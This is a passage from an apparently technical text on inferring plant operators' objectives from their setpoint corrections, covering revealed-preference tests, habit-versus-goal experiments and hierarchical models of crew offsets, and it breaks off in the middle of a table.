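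Adding goods weakens the test further. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of observations, the share of random choices that pass approaches 100% as the number of goods grows. A contradiction arises only if spending shifts enough towards particular goods at particular times, which rarely happens when it is divided at random among many goods.

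Their simulations used price variation modelled on grocery purchases in the Denver area. With 24 goods and ten observations, 99.96% of random choices passed the test. An analyst who treated each hour's oxygen setpoint as a separate good would have 24 goods, and so might learn almost nothing from ten days of corrections. Electricity prices may vary less than grocery prices, which would make the test better at detecting random choices. With 25 observations, 90% of random choices passed when there were 14 goods. Halving the spread of prices raised that number of goods to 42.

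Stronger assumptions also make it harder for random choices to pass. When Crawford and Tian divided the 24 goods into six groups and assumed that preferences within each group did not depend on the other groups, at most 7% of random choices passed. This assumption is doubtful for hours of the day, because air supplied at 02:00 affects how much the tank needs at 06:00.

### Contradictions caused by noise

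A consistent person can fail Afriat's test if the data contain errors. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) raises this problem for an observer trying to work out from a radar's signals whether it is pursuing an objective. Krishnamurthy's solution is to find the smallest allowance *T* that makes the inequalities solvable:

*Uₛ* ≤ *Uₖ* + λ*ₖ* × (*pₖ* · (*xₛ* − *xₖ*) + *T*).

The analyst then simulates the errors many times. Each time, they calculate the largest contradiction that errors alone could produce,

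*M* = largest value of *pₖ* · (*eₖ* − *eₛ*) over all pairs of occasions,

where *eₖ* is the simulated error on occasion *k*. If *M* reaches *T* in fewer than 5% of simulations, the analyst rejects the idea of a stable objective. The chance of wrongly rejecting it is then at most 5%, provided that the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

In the two-day example, *T* is €30. If the errors in each setpoint have a standard deviation of 0.03 mg/L, *M* reaches €30 in about 0.2% of simulations, so the contradiction is probably real. If the standard deviation is 0.3 mg/L, as it is within each crew in the running example, *M* reaches €30 in about 73% of simulations, so two contradictory days from such a crew would not prove that the contradiction is real.

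The errors Krishnamurthy considers arise when an observer measures someone else's actions. A plant log records setpoints exactly, so the relevant scatter comes from the operators. The analyst has to estimate that scatter separately, and if the estimate were too high, almost any log would pass the test for a stable objective.

Krishnamurthy also shows how the observer can vary the conditions a radar faces so that the test misses fewer inconsistent radars. A plant could do something similar on a training simulator by choosing electricity prices that give an inconsistent operator more chances to contradict themselves.

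### Scoring how nearly decisions are optimal

Inverse optimization replaces a pass or fail with a score, but requires the analyst to assume the form of the problem. For linear problems, Chan and colleagues define

ρ = 1 − (error under the best-fitting objective) / (average error under the candidate objectives).

Each limit on the decision has one candidate objective, and Chan and colleagues prove that one of these always fits best. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) extends the score to a series of decisions by adding up the errors.

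Suppose an operator sets the oxygen in two tanks. Each needs at least 1.0 mg/L, and their average must be at least 1.6. On Monday the operator chooses 1.0 and 2.6, and on Tuesday 2.6 and 1.0. The error is how far the choice exceeds the lowest possible value.

| Candidate objective | Monday's error (mg/L) | Tuesday's error (mg/L) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least oxygen in tank 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
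| Least oxygen in tank 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Lowest average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each day scores a perfect 1 on its own, because one candidate explains it exactly. Together the two days score 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. An operator who chose 1.8 for both tanks on both days would also score 0.67, because with this measure of error the combined score depends only on the average decision. Scoring each day separately distinguishes the two operators, since the steady one gets 0.67 every time.

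Chan and colleagues give no universal threshold for an acceptable score. They warn that adding a term to the objective never lowers ρ, so a higher score may only mean that the model is more flexible. The change in score from one model to the next may be more informative than the score itself.

### Simulating the log

*Posterior predictive checks* work with any model that can generate corrections, including the Boltzmann model. After fitting the model, the analyst draws an objective and a β from the probabilities it assigns, then simulates a log with the same shifts and plant conditions as the real one. The analyst repeats the draw and simulation a thousand times, then compares a summary of the real log with the same summary of the simulated ones. The earlier calculation that ten decisions had only a 2% chance of including no "leave" was a simple check of this kind.

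The choice of summary determines what the check can detect. The average correction is a poor one, because fitting the model has already made it match. Comparisons by crew, plant state and hour are more useful. The checks below use the 40 corrections in the running example and assume that eight of them came in the first hour of a 12-hour shift.

| Summary | Model that produced the simulations | Real log | Simulated logs at least as extreme |
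|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the highest and lowest crew averages | All crews behave alike | 0.5 mg/L | About 1% |
| Extra correction by crews A and C when sludge settles badly | Crews differ, but settling has no effect | 0.5 mg/L | Less than 1% |
| Corrections in the first hour of a shift | Corrections are equally likely at any hour | 8 of 40 | About 2% |

The first result suggests that the model needs to distinguish between crews, though differences in settling could also produce this result. The second suggests adding settling to the model. The third is a reason to run the jump test on the handovers.

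A model can match every summary and still have the wrong objective, if another objective predicts the same corrections. The checks can also be too lenient, because the analyst fits and judges the model on the same log. Comparing the simulations with a month left out of the fitting is a stricter check.

### Consistent for the wrong reason

If the analyst allows enough objectives, any log of corrections will fit at least one. An objective that gives air more weight on nights when electricity is expensive would explain the two contradictory nights at the start of this section, and it might be right if prices peak when the sewage load does. But an objective with a separate weight for every night could fit any log, and it would be useless for predicting the next night's corrections. It is safer to choose the set of objectives before looking at the corrections, and then to calculate how often random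 corrections would fit one of them.

A habit can also pass the consistency test. An operator who enters 1.9 mg/L every night, whatever the price, never contradicts an earlier choice and so gets a perfect efficiency index. The log fits any objective that ranks 1.9 at least as high as the alternatives, including one under which every setpoint is equally good. Consistency therefore doesn't show that the operator still has a reason for the setting.

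### Operators who are still learning

An operator with a fixed goal can fail these tests while still learning how to achieve it. For example, the operator who chose 1.9 mg/L on the expensive night may have discovered during the following week that 1.7 was enough, which would change the operator's beliefs about the plant but not the goal.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically what an observer can infer in this situation. One of the two kinds of learner it considers is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify a good action by guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one. If values run from 0 to 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own. But no method can reliably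 recover how much the learner values the other actions, because the learner may never try them.

The other kind of learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually approach the truth. Because this learner continues to choose inferior options at a steady rate, their frequencies reveal how much worse they are:

difference in value = ln(ratio of frequencies) / β.

Suppose an operator with β = 2 chooses 1.9 on 70 nights out of 100, 1.7 on 20 and 2.1 on 10. The estimated value of 1.9 is then 0.63 higher than that of 1.7 and 0.97 higher than that of 2.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of such estimates shrinks over time if the learner, here the operator, improves quickly enough and keeps trying every option. An operator who soon settled on 1.9 for good would reveal only that 1.9 was best.

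These results assume that the learner finds out the value of each action immediately and that the observer knows β. At a treatment works, the effect on settling may take days to appear, so operators will probably learn more slowly. An analyst could repeat the consistency tests without the corrections from a new operator's first few months. If the contradictions disappear, learning is a plausible explanation, although a change of goal could produce the same result. Learning becomes more plausible if several newcomers who started on different dates go through a similar period of inconsistency.

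### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Even a complete record of what a crew would do in every situation would not determine what the crew wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They describe a person by a *reward* *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's errors and biases:

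behaviour = *p*(*R*).

Any reward can explain any behaviour, given the right planner. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. Several combinations of reward and planner could therefore explain why a crew always enters 1.9 mg/L.

| What the crew wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| A sensible balance of ammonia margin and energy use | Well |
| The exact opposite | As badly as possible |
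| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule |
| To enter 1.9 mg/L | Well |

All four predict the same log, so more corrections cannot distinguish them. The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both β and the cost leaves every probability unchanged. Learning algorithms avoid this by restricting β to nonnegative values, which amounts to assuming that people do not systematically choose what they like least.

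When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The last two descriptions in the table need little more than the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest. The "exact opposite" description is nearly as short as the sensible one because it only reverses two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible description is likely to be longer than the degenerate ones because it must specify which of people's many quirks are mistakes.

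Critics object to this last step because a sensible description could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The same argument might also count against simplicity in physics, where a list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature, yet simplicity remains useful there. These are reasonable objections to the claim that sensible descriptions are too complex, but they don't solve the problem of the reversed goal.

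The usual reply is to accept the result and add assumptions about what people are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann also recommend this, and call the added assumptions *normative assumptions*. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

An analyst might assume that operators do not want to breach the discharge limit, that experienced operators choose well more often than badly, and that they usually explain their reasons honestly. Corrections can then help to choose among the objectives that fit these assumptions. The analyst should state such assumptions and discuss them with the operators, because the log alone is not enough to verify them.

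## Is a repeated adjustment a goal or a habit?

An operator who enters the same setpoint every night may be pursuing a current goal or following an old routine, and observing more nights under the same conditions can't show which. The two lead to different behaviour only when the reason for the adjustment disappears. Psychologists therefore call behaviour habitual if it continues after its outcome has lost its value.

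### The devaluation test

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call an action goal-directed if it rests on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action produces it. If the desire goes, the action should stop. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes how Adams and Dickinson tested this on rats in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused it.

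When the lever was returned, it delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing it. They pressed less if they now refused the pellet they had worked for, so they must have known that the lever had delivered that pellet. After much longer training, however, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

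Whether an action becomes a habit depends on how it is rewarded as well as how much it is trained. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding rats for pressing a lever. In one, every press had the same chance of producing food, so faster pressing earned more. In the other, food became available only after a delay, so faster pressing soon earned nothing extra. Even when the researchers matched the chance of food per press, only the first group pressed less once the food had lost its value. Dickinson proposed that animals learn what an action achieves by seeing the outcome vary with it.

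If the same is true of operators, habits should form most easily where the adjustment never varies. An operator who adds 0.5 mg/L of oxygen every night can't see how the ammonia would respond to a different amount, as they could if they added 0.2 on some nights and 0.6 on others.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had spent three days pressing keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it, while people with one day of practice cut back. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training, and failed each time. In their last experiment, people pressed for M&Ms or popcorn, and the one-day group pressed about 2,100 times in training while the three-day group pressed about 11,400 times. After eating as much as they wanted of one snack, both groups reduced their pressing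 for it by similar amounts.

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed what the action achieved instead of what the reward was worth. During training, pressing a key brought coins 60% of the time and not pressing brought none. In the test, not pressing brought coins 90% of the time. In the first of three experiments, people practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only 6. Pressing fell from 90% to 38% of opportunities for the more practised response and from 88% to 36% for the less practised one, so four times as much practice made no difference. The other two experiments found no effect of practice either.

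Some researchers have concluded that a single day of training is enough to form a habit, which would explain why further training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these "habitual" people still wanted the snacks, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes cost money in the test. Most of their 107 participants then adjusted. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions or to still value the outcome that was meant to lose its value.

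*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* does report success with a phone game, in which longer training made people less sensitive to a loss in the outcome's value. But the people who played most were the most likely to stay goal-directed, so frequent repetition alone is a poor sign of habit.

Most of these experiments lasted days, whereas operators repeat adjustments for years. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. The laboratory failures therefore don't show that operators lack habits, but they are a reason not to assume that an adjustment is a habit merely because an operator has made it a thousand times.

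Even when a person clearly keeps repeating an action after its outcome has lost its value, the devaluation test can't show whether the habit is strong or the person is bad at keeping the goal in mind. A tired operator at 04:00 might repeat an old adjustment because they have lost track of the goal.

### How observers explain a repeated action

People who read a plant's log have to judge whether each action was planned or habitual, and they seem inclined to assume it was planned. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 people a map on which someone walked home from work by the shortest route. Some saw the walk twice and others eight times. A shortcut then opened, and participants predicted which way the walker would go.

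After two walks, 94% of participants predicted the shortcut, and after eight walks 86% still did. Gershman and colleagues compare this with studies of virtual mazes, in which most people overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. In another version, participants estimated how likely a commuter was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days on the old route. Their estimates rose clearly with the number of days only when the question mentioned habit.

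The result was different for a story in which a new employee hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants rated which way he would turn it, from 0 (certain to turn it anticlockwise) to 100 (certain to turn it clockwise). The average rating was 83 if his doors at home opened clockwise and 41 if they opened anticlockwise. When his doors at home opened anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first.

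Information about the man's past and how rushed he was changed these judgements. A log of old and new setpoints contains neither. To recognize a habit, an analyst would need to know, for instance, that the operator trained when the controller always recommended 1.5 mg/L. A learner that treats every correction as a choice in pursuit of some objective always makes the assumption that most of the people looking at the map made.

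### When steady preference looks like habit

Economists met this problem in employment records, where people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two reasons. Under *true state dependence*, having worked changes something, such as a person's skills or preferences, that makes further work more likely. Under *spurious state dependence*, some people were always more likely to work, and their past employment only reflects that difference.

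Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing red means that the event happens. If each person's urn has a different but fixed mixture, past draws help to predict the next one without affecting it. If everyone starts with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls, each red draw makes the next draw more likely to be red. The analyst needs the order of events to tell these cases apart, because totals for each person aren't enough.

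For an operator *i*, the corrections can be written as

*a*(*t*) = μ*ᵢ* + ρ*a*(*t* − 1) + γ*x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

where *a*(*t*) is the correction on occasion *t*, μ*ᵢ* is the operator's own stable tendency, *x*(*t*) is a plant condition such as poor settling, γ is the response to it, and *e*(*t*) is random error. The number ρ is the share of the last correction that carries over into the next. Habit would make ρ positive, while a steady preference belongs in μ*ᵢ*.

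Suppose two operators each make five corrections under identical conditions.

| Operator | Corrections in order (mg/L) | Average of those that follow a smaller correction | Average of those that follow a larger correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.5, +0.5, +0.7, +0.7, +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Second | 0.0, 0.0, +0.2, +0.2, 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

For either operator alone, the last correction is no help in predicting the next, so ρ is zero. But if the analyst pools the data and gives both operators the same μ, large corrections tend to follow large ones, simply because the first operator made them all. The estimate of ρ becomes

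variance between operators / (variance between operators + variance within operators)

= 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.01) = 0.86.

The analyst would conclude that 86% of each correction carries over from the last, when nothing does. With the more realistic spread of 0.3 mg/L within each operator, the false estimate would still be 41%. Heckman found the same kind of error in data on married women's employment, where methods that controlled poorly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past work. With better controls, though, some effect remained for women past their childbearing years.

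Giving each operator a separate μ*ᵢ* removes this error but introduces a small one in the other direction. With ten corrections per operator and no carry-over, the estimate of ρ averages about −0.1, because each operator's mean is estimated from the same few corrections as ρ.

Separate values of μ*ᵢ* also don't account for unrecorded conditions that change slowly. Heckman's last urn represents these conditions: after each draw, someone replaces some of the balls at random, whatever the draw was, so recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do. Similarly, if sludge settled badly for two weeks, an operator with no habit would make similar corrections throughout that time.

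A condition that ends abruptly gives better evidence. Suppose a problem lasts one day and adds 0.4 mg/L to that day's correction. If ρ is 0.5, the next correction will still be 0.2 mg/L higher than usual, and the one after that 0.1 mg/L higher. If ρ is zero, the next correction should be back to its usual level.

Without such a change, the question may have no answer. If an operator adds exactly 0.5 every time, the data fit both μ = 0.5 with ρ = 0 and μ = 0.1 with ρ = 0.8, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Even a well-measured ρ may not reflect habit. In Heckman's account, experience can change behaviour by teaching people something useful, and an operator who has run the tank at 2.0 mg/L knows more about how it behaves there.

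### Repetition mistaken for value

Models of how people learn from rewards can lead to the same confusion. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, had people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. Under a model without a tendency to repeat choices, people appeared to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers added the tendency. Simulations showed the opposite mistake: under a model that allowed only for repetition, learners who really did favour good outcomes appeared to have a habit of repeating that they didn't have.

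Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people who learned which response went with which picture. Two processes together best explained their choices. One was a short-lived memory of what had worked, and the other was a slow-building tendency to repeat whatever they had done before for that picture, right or wrong. Neither process estimates the value of an action in the usual way, but together they produce choices that look very much as if they were based on such estimates.

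To see how this would distort an inferred objective, let the default tendency in Xing's formula be a tendency κ to repeat the last setting:

log odds of repeating the last setting = β × (its advantage in value) + κ.

If an operator repeats a setting nine times out of ten, the log odds are about 2.2. With β = 2 and no repetition term, the setting appears 1.1 units better than the alternative, but adding a repetition term of κ = 2.2 removes that advantage. The analyst therefore needs cases where the better setting differs from the previous one.

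### Changes that remove the reason

A plant can't make operators ill after they add air, but reasons for adjustments disappear in the normal course of work.

| What changes | If the adjustment serves a current goal | If it is a habit | What else could explain no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician recalibrates a meter that read 0.4 mg/L too high | The operator stops adding 0.4 | The operator goes on adding 0.4 | Nobody told the operator |
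| A new tariff ends cheap electricity at night | An operator who added air because it was cheap stops | The extra air continues | Price was never the reason |
| Maintenance staff repair a sticking valve | The operator leaves the controller in automatic | The operator still switches to manual | The operator doubts the repair |
| A software update raises the recommendation | The operator adds less | The operator adds as much as before | The operator thinks the new figure is still too low |

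The last column matters because of what Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found. An operator who keeps making the adjustment after the repair may still be pursuing a goal if they haven't heard about the repair or had a different reason for the adjustment all along. Before calling it a habit, the analyst should check that the operator knew about the repair and ask what the adjustment was for.

The test also requires the operator to make the adjustment again each time, because a forgotten override involves no new decision. It works best at plants where the controller resets to its own value every day or every shift.

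The first few corrections after the change are the most informative. Experimenters withhold rewards during the test so that nobody can learn from the results, but an operator who keeps adding air after the meter's recalibration will soon see high oxygen readings or a larger power bill. If the operator stops adding the extra air only then, they may have been following a habit until the results made them notice it. Comparison with a second tank where nothing changed helps show whether all corrections shrank that week for some other reason.

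### When the recommendation changes

Suppose the controller in the invented plant recommends 1.5 mg/L and an operator always adds 0.5 mg/L. After a software update, the controller recommends 1.9 mg/L under the same conditions. At least four kinds of operator would have made the same adjustment before the update.

| What the operator is doing | Correction before (mg/L) | Correction after (mg/L) | Setpoint after (mg/L) |
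|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming at 2.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 2.0 |
| Repeating the routine "add 0.5" | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2.4 |
| Repeating the routine "enter 2.0" | +0.5 | +0.1 | 2.0 |
| Allowing for a controller believed to be 0.5 too low | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2.4 |

The change distinguishes an operator who aims at 2.0 from one who habitually adds 0.5. With a spread of 0.3 mg/L in each operator's corrections, a single correction of +0.5 after the update favours habit over goal by only about 2.4 to 1. Five corrections that average +0.5 favour habit by about 85 to 1, if their scatter is independent.

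An operator may also fall between the two. If half of each correction carries over (ρ = 0.5), the corrections after the update would be +0.3, +0.2 and +0.15, approaching +0.1. A fading habit could produce this pattern, but so could an operator's slowly growing trust in the new recommendation.

The test can't separate someone who aims at 2.0 from someone who types 2.0 without thinking. Telling them apart requires a change at the plant that alters which entry is right. If a technician finds that the meter reads 0.2 mg/L too high and corrects it, an operator who wants the same true oxygen level should now enter 1.8, while an operator acting from habit would still enter 2.0.

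It also can't distinguish a routine of adding 0.5 from a belief that the controller always aims too low. If the update was meant to fix that fault, managers can tell the operators so and show them why the new figure already includes their usual margin. An operator who accepts the explanation and still adds 0.5 is probably following a routine. Changes in the recommendation caused by plant conditions are less useful here. When the recommendation rises to 1.9 because the sewage load has grown, an operator who has always wanted more margin than the controller allows may have good reason to keep adding 0.5.

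De Wit and colleagues describe a field study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. An analyst could run a similar test by describing the plant's condition to operators outside the control room and asking which setpoint they would choose. If they write down 2.0 and then enter 2.4 at the console under the same conditions, the familiar surroundings may be prompting the higher setting.

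The other comparison is between quiet and busy periods. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained people for six days to give one of two responses to each of four pictures, then swapped the responses for two of the pictures. With less than half a second to prepare, people often gave the old response. With 0.3 seconds more, they did so about 19 percentage points less often. An operator who adds 0.1 on quiet nights but 0.5 when alarms are going off might likewise be falling back on a routine.

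That inference is weak, since operators have minutes rather than fractions of a second, and a busy night may call for more oxygen. Rafei and colleagues also ran a devaluation test with the same training, in which extra time did not reduce people's responses to the outcome that had lost its value. Over the week, participants' recall of which outcome went with which picture fell from 93% correct to 79%. Once the researchers excluded two people who had not followed the instructions, those who remembered less also looked more habitual. Some apparent habits may therefore come from forgetting what an action was for.

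### "Sweet spots" and forgotten reasons

McMillan blames some overly wide margins on "sweet spots", which may be habits rather than goals. He warns that staff may be reluctant to accept that these and old "war stories" are not valid reasons for running a plant further from its limits. He suggests testing such settings by simulation, or by running the plant at a higher or lower setpoint for a while. He does not say how many favourite settings turned out to be pointless.

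Some sweet spots reflect a current goal rather than a habit. McMillan observes that operators who have no live measure of how well the process is doing will naturally pick the setpoint that seems to involve the least disruption, stress and extra work. The plant's managers may not share that goal. The operator's choice should shift when the reason for it changes. For example, an operator who ran oxygen high to avoid trouble would have less reason to do so if a new alarm system made low oxygen easier to deal with.

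Other sweet spots may be habits with a sound origin. Gershman and colleagues point out that people have habits only because the same actions reliably worked in the past. As long as the surroundings stay the same, repeating those actions saves effort and usually works well. McMillan's list of causes includes worn equipment and unknown changes in raw materials, either of which could once have justified a cautious setting. The operator may have forgotten the cause, or learned the setting from a trainer who never explained it. Like the supermarket managers' overrides, the setting may still reflect something the software leaves out.

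A war story is usually about a rare event, so it is hard to check against recent data. Suppose crews at the invented plant have kept the tank's oxygen at 2.0 mg/L ever since an outbreak of bulking that nobody now on the staff remembers. The extra oxygen may be why the log for the past two years contains no bulking, but the lack of bulking also makes the oxygen look like waste.

A trial at 1.5 mg/L would help only if it lasted long enough. If bulking occurred at random about once every two years at the lower setting, there would be an 88% chance of seeing none in a three-month trial. Microscopy of the sludge during the trial would be a better guide because it gives early warning of bulking.

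The effect of habit on the evidence can be put in numbers. Suppose a goal-directed operator adds 0.5 mg/L on 90% of nights if the plant still needs the extra oxygen, and on 10% if it does not. A habitual operator adds it every night in either case. If *h* is the probability that the operator is acting from habit, one such correction favours a present need by

(*h* + 0.9(1 − *h*)) / (*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*)).

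| Probability of habit (*h*) | Odds in favour of a present need |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 |

If an analyst establishes that the adjustment is a habit, the odds that the plant needs the oxygen fall towards even but never below. The adjustment no longer counts as evidence that the plant needs the oxygen, but the finding isn't evidence that the plant can do without it.

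## How can shared objectives be separated from each operator's own offset?

When several crews correct the same controller, what their corrections have in common may reflect what the plant should aim for, while the rest belongs to particular crews or occasions. A *hierarchical model* estimates the shared part and each crew's departure from it together. Averaging all the corrections would hide the differences between crews, and studying each crew alone would ignore useful information in the other crews' data.

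### The parts of a correction

The model treats each correction as a sum:

correction = shared shift + operator offset + operator-by-situation term + residual.

The *shared shift* is the average change across crews. It can vary with conditions; for example, every crew may add more air when the sludge settles badly. In the terms used earlier, the operator offset is level noise, the *operator-by-situation term* (a crew's own response to particular conditions) is stable pattern noise, and the *residual* is occasion noise.

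Suppose crews B and D in the invented plant each made five of their ten corrections in dry weather and five in wet. The offsets below are relative to the average of these two crews alone.

| Crew and weather | Average correction (mg/L) | Shared shift | Operator offset | Crew-by-weather term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, dry | +0.3 | +0.35 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| B, wet | +0.7 | +0.55 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
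| D, dry | +0.4 | +0.35 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| D, wet | +0.4 | +0.55 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

These estimates are rough. With a spread of 0.3 mg/L in individual corrections, the crew-by-weather term of 0.10 is only about 1.5 times its standard error. If each crew had made just one correction in each kind of weather, this term would have been indistinguishable from the residual.

### How much of a crew's average to believe

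In the running example, crews A to D made average corrections of +0.6, +0.5, +0.1 and +0.4 mg/L. The calculations below leave out settling, which accounted for 0.3 of the 0.5 mg/L gap between crews A and C.

The shared shift is the overall mean, 0.4. The four averages have a variance of about 0.047, but some of that is chance. Each is an average of ten corrections with a variance of 0.3² = 0.09, so chance alone would contribute 0.09/10 = 0.009. Subtracting this leaves a between-crew variance of about 0.038, or a standard deviation of 0.19 mg/L.

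The model then pulls each crew's average towards the shared shift:

estimate = shared shift + *k* × (crew's average − shared shift),

*k* = between-crew variance / (between-crew variance + within-crew variance / number of corrections).

Here *k* is 0.038/(0.038 + 0.009), or about 0.81, so crew C's estimate moves from 0.10 to about 0.16, and crew A's from 0.60 to 0.56. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. They adjust the estimates because a crew's extreme average is probably due partly to chance, so its next ten corrections are likely to be a little less extreme.

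The pull is stronger when there is less evidence. If a new crew's first correction is +1.0, *k* is 0.30 and the model's estimate of the crew's usual correction is about +0.58. If the crew averages +1.0 over ten corrections, the estimate rises to +0.88.

These figures come from treating the between-crew variance as known, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. But four crews are too few to measure it well. A rough 95% interval for the standard deviation between crews runs from 0.08 to 0.80 mg/L, and over that range crew C's estimate would fall from 0.28 to 0.10. *Hierarchical Bayes* is safer with so few crews because it averages over the plausible values of the variance instead of choosing one.

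*PEBS* (2026) applies empirical Bayes to people's ratings of language model answers. Raters use the scale differently, and a model fitted to their pooled ratings describes an average rater who may resemble none of them. It therefore estimates a separate shift and stretch for each rater and pulls both towards typical values. In a control room, a difference in stretch would mean, for example, that one crew makes changes twice as large as another crew's in response to the same worry.

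### A comparison with gauge studies

Manufacturers use a similar calculation to check measuring instruments. In a *gauge repeatability and reproducibility study*, several people each measure the same parts several times. *Repeatability* is the variation when one person measures the same part again, and *reproducibility* is the variation between people. In the running example, the within-crew variance of 0.09 corresponds to repeatability and the between-crew variance of 0.038 to reproducibility, so differences between crews make up about 30% of the total variance.

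The comparison with a gauge study is imperfect. A factory can have the same part measured twice, but the same plant state can't be repeated, so the 0.09 includes responses to real changes in the plant. A gauge study can also count every difference between people as error because a part has one true length, but two crews may have good reasons to want different oxygen levels.

A training simulator could supply the missing repeats. For choices with two possible answers, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that

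disagreement between different people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2.

If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, τ is the variance between people's average answers, so it measures only lasting differences. Suppose operators who see the same simulated night raise the oxygen setpoint 60% of the time and lower it 40% of the time. Two randomly chosen operators will then disagree 48% of the time. If operators who see the night again also reverse their own choices 48% of the time, they have no lasting differences, but if they never reverse a choice, all the disagreement is lasting. The operators must not recognize the repeated night, or they may copy their first answer.

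### Forty corrections or four crews?

Crew A's ten corrections all contain the same offset, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about crews in general. An analyst who treats all 40 corrections as independent will get a 95% interval for the shared shift of about 0.29 to 0.51 mg/L, which makes the evidence that crews in general want more oxygen look stronger than it is.

Using the four crew averages as the data gives a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.74. The standard error roughly doubles, from 0.055 to 0.108. The multiplier applied to it also rises, from 2.0 to 3.2, because four averages give a poor estimate of their own spread.

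The variance of the estimated shared shift is

(between-crew variance + within-crew variance / corrections per crew) / number of crews.

Adding corrections from the same crews shrinks only the within-crew part, while adding crews shrinks both parts. The table assumes that the mean and the two variances stay the same.

| Crews | Corrections per crew | Total corrections | 95% interval for the shared shift (mg/L) |
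|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.06 to 0.74 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.27 to 0.53 |

Collecting ten times as many corrections from the same four crews barely narrows the interval, but spreading the original 40 corrections over eight crews narrows it by about two-fifths. Few plants have eight crews, but many have 20 operators, and if the log reliably identifies them, the model can include an offset for each operator within their crew. However, operators on the same crew influence each other, so 20 operators in four crews provide less information than 20 independent operators.

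The wide interval applies to crews in general, including any that the plant might form later. For the average behavior of these four crews alone, their offsets are part of the quantity being estimated, and the interval is about 0.30 to 0.50.

The model also prevents the busiest crew from dominating the estimate of the shared shift. If crew A had made 100 corrections instead of ten, with the same average, the plain average of all 130 corrections would rise to 0.54, while the hierarchical estimate would be 0.41.

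### From offsets to objectives

An offset in a setpoint does not show what a crew is trying to achieve. To infer that, the model can give each operator *i* their own weights on energy use and ammonia margin,

θᵢ = θ + δᵢ,

where θ is the shared objective and δᵢ is the operator's departure from it. Each operator then makes Boltzmann choices with their own confidence parameter, βᵢ.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, set out an early model of this kind. Each expert has their own objective and β, both drawn from distributions that the learner must also infer. Their simplest algorithm generates many hypothetical populations of experts, calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each, and averages the populations' objectives, weighted by those probabilities. They found the Boltzmann formula hard to justify, and also offered a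 version that starts from assumptions about how far from optimal the experts are.

As with a single operator, each operator's choices reveal only the product βᵢ × θᵢ. If the squares of the weights in θᵢ must add up to 1, the direction of this product gives the operator's objective and its length gives βᵢ.

| Operator | Estimated product (energy, margin) | β | Weights (energy, margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
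| First | 1.2, 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
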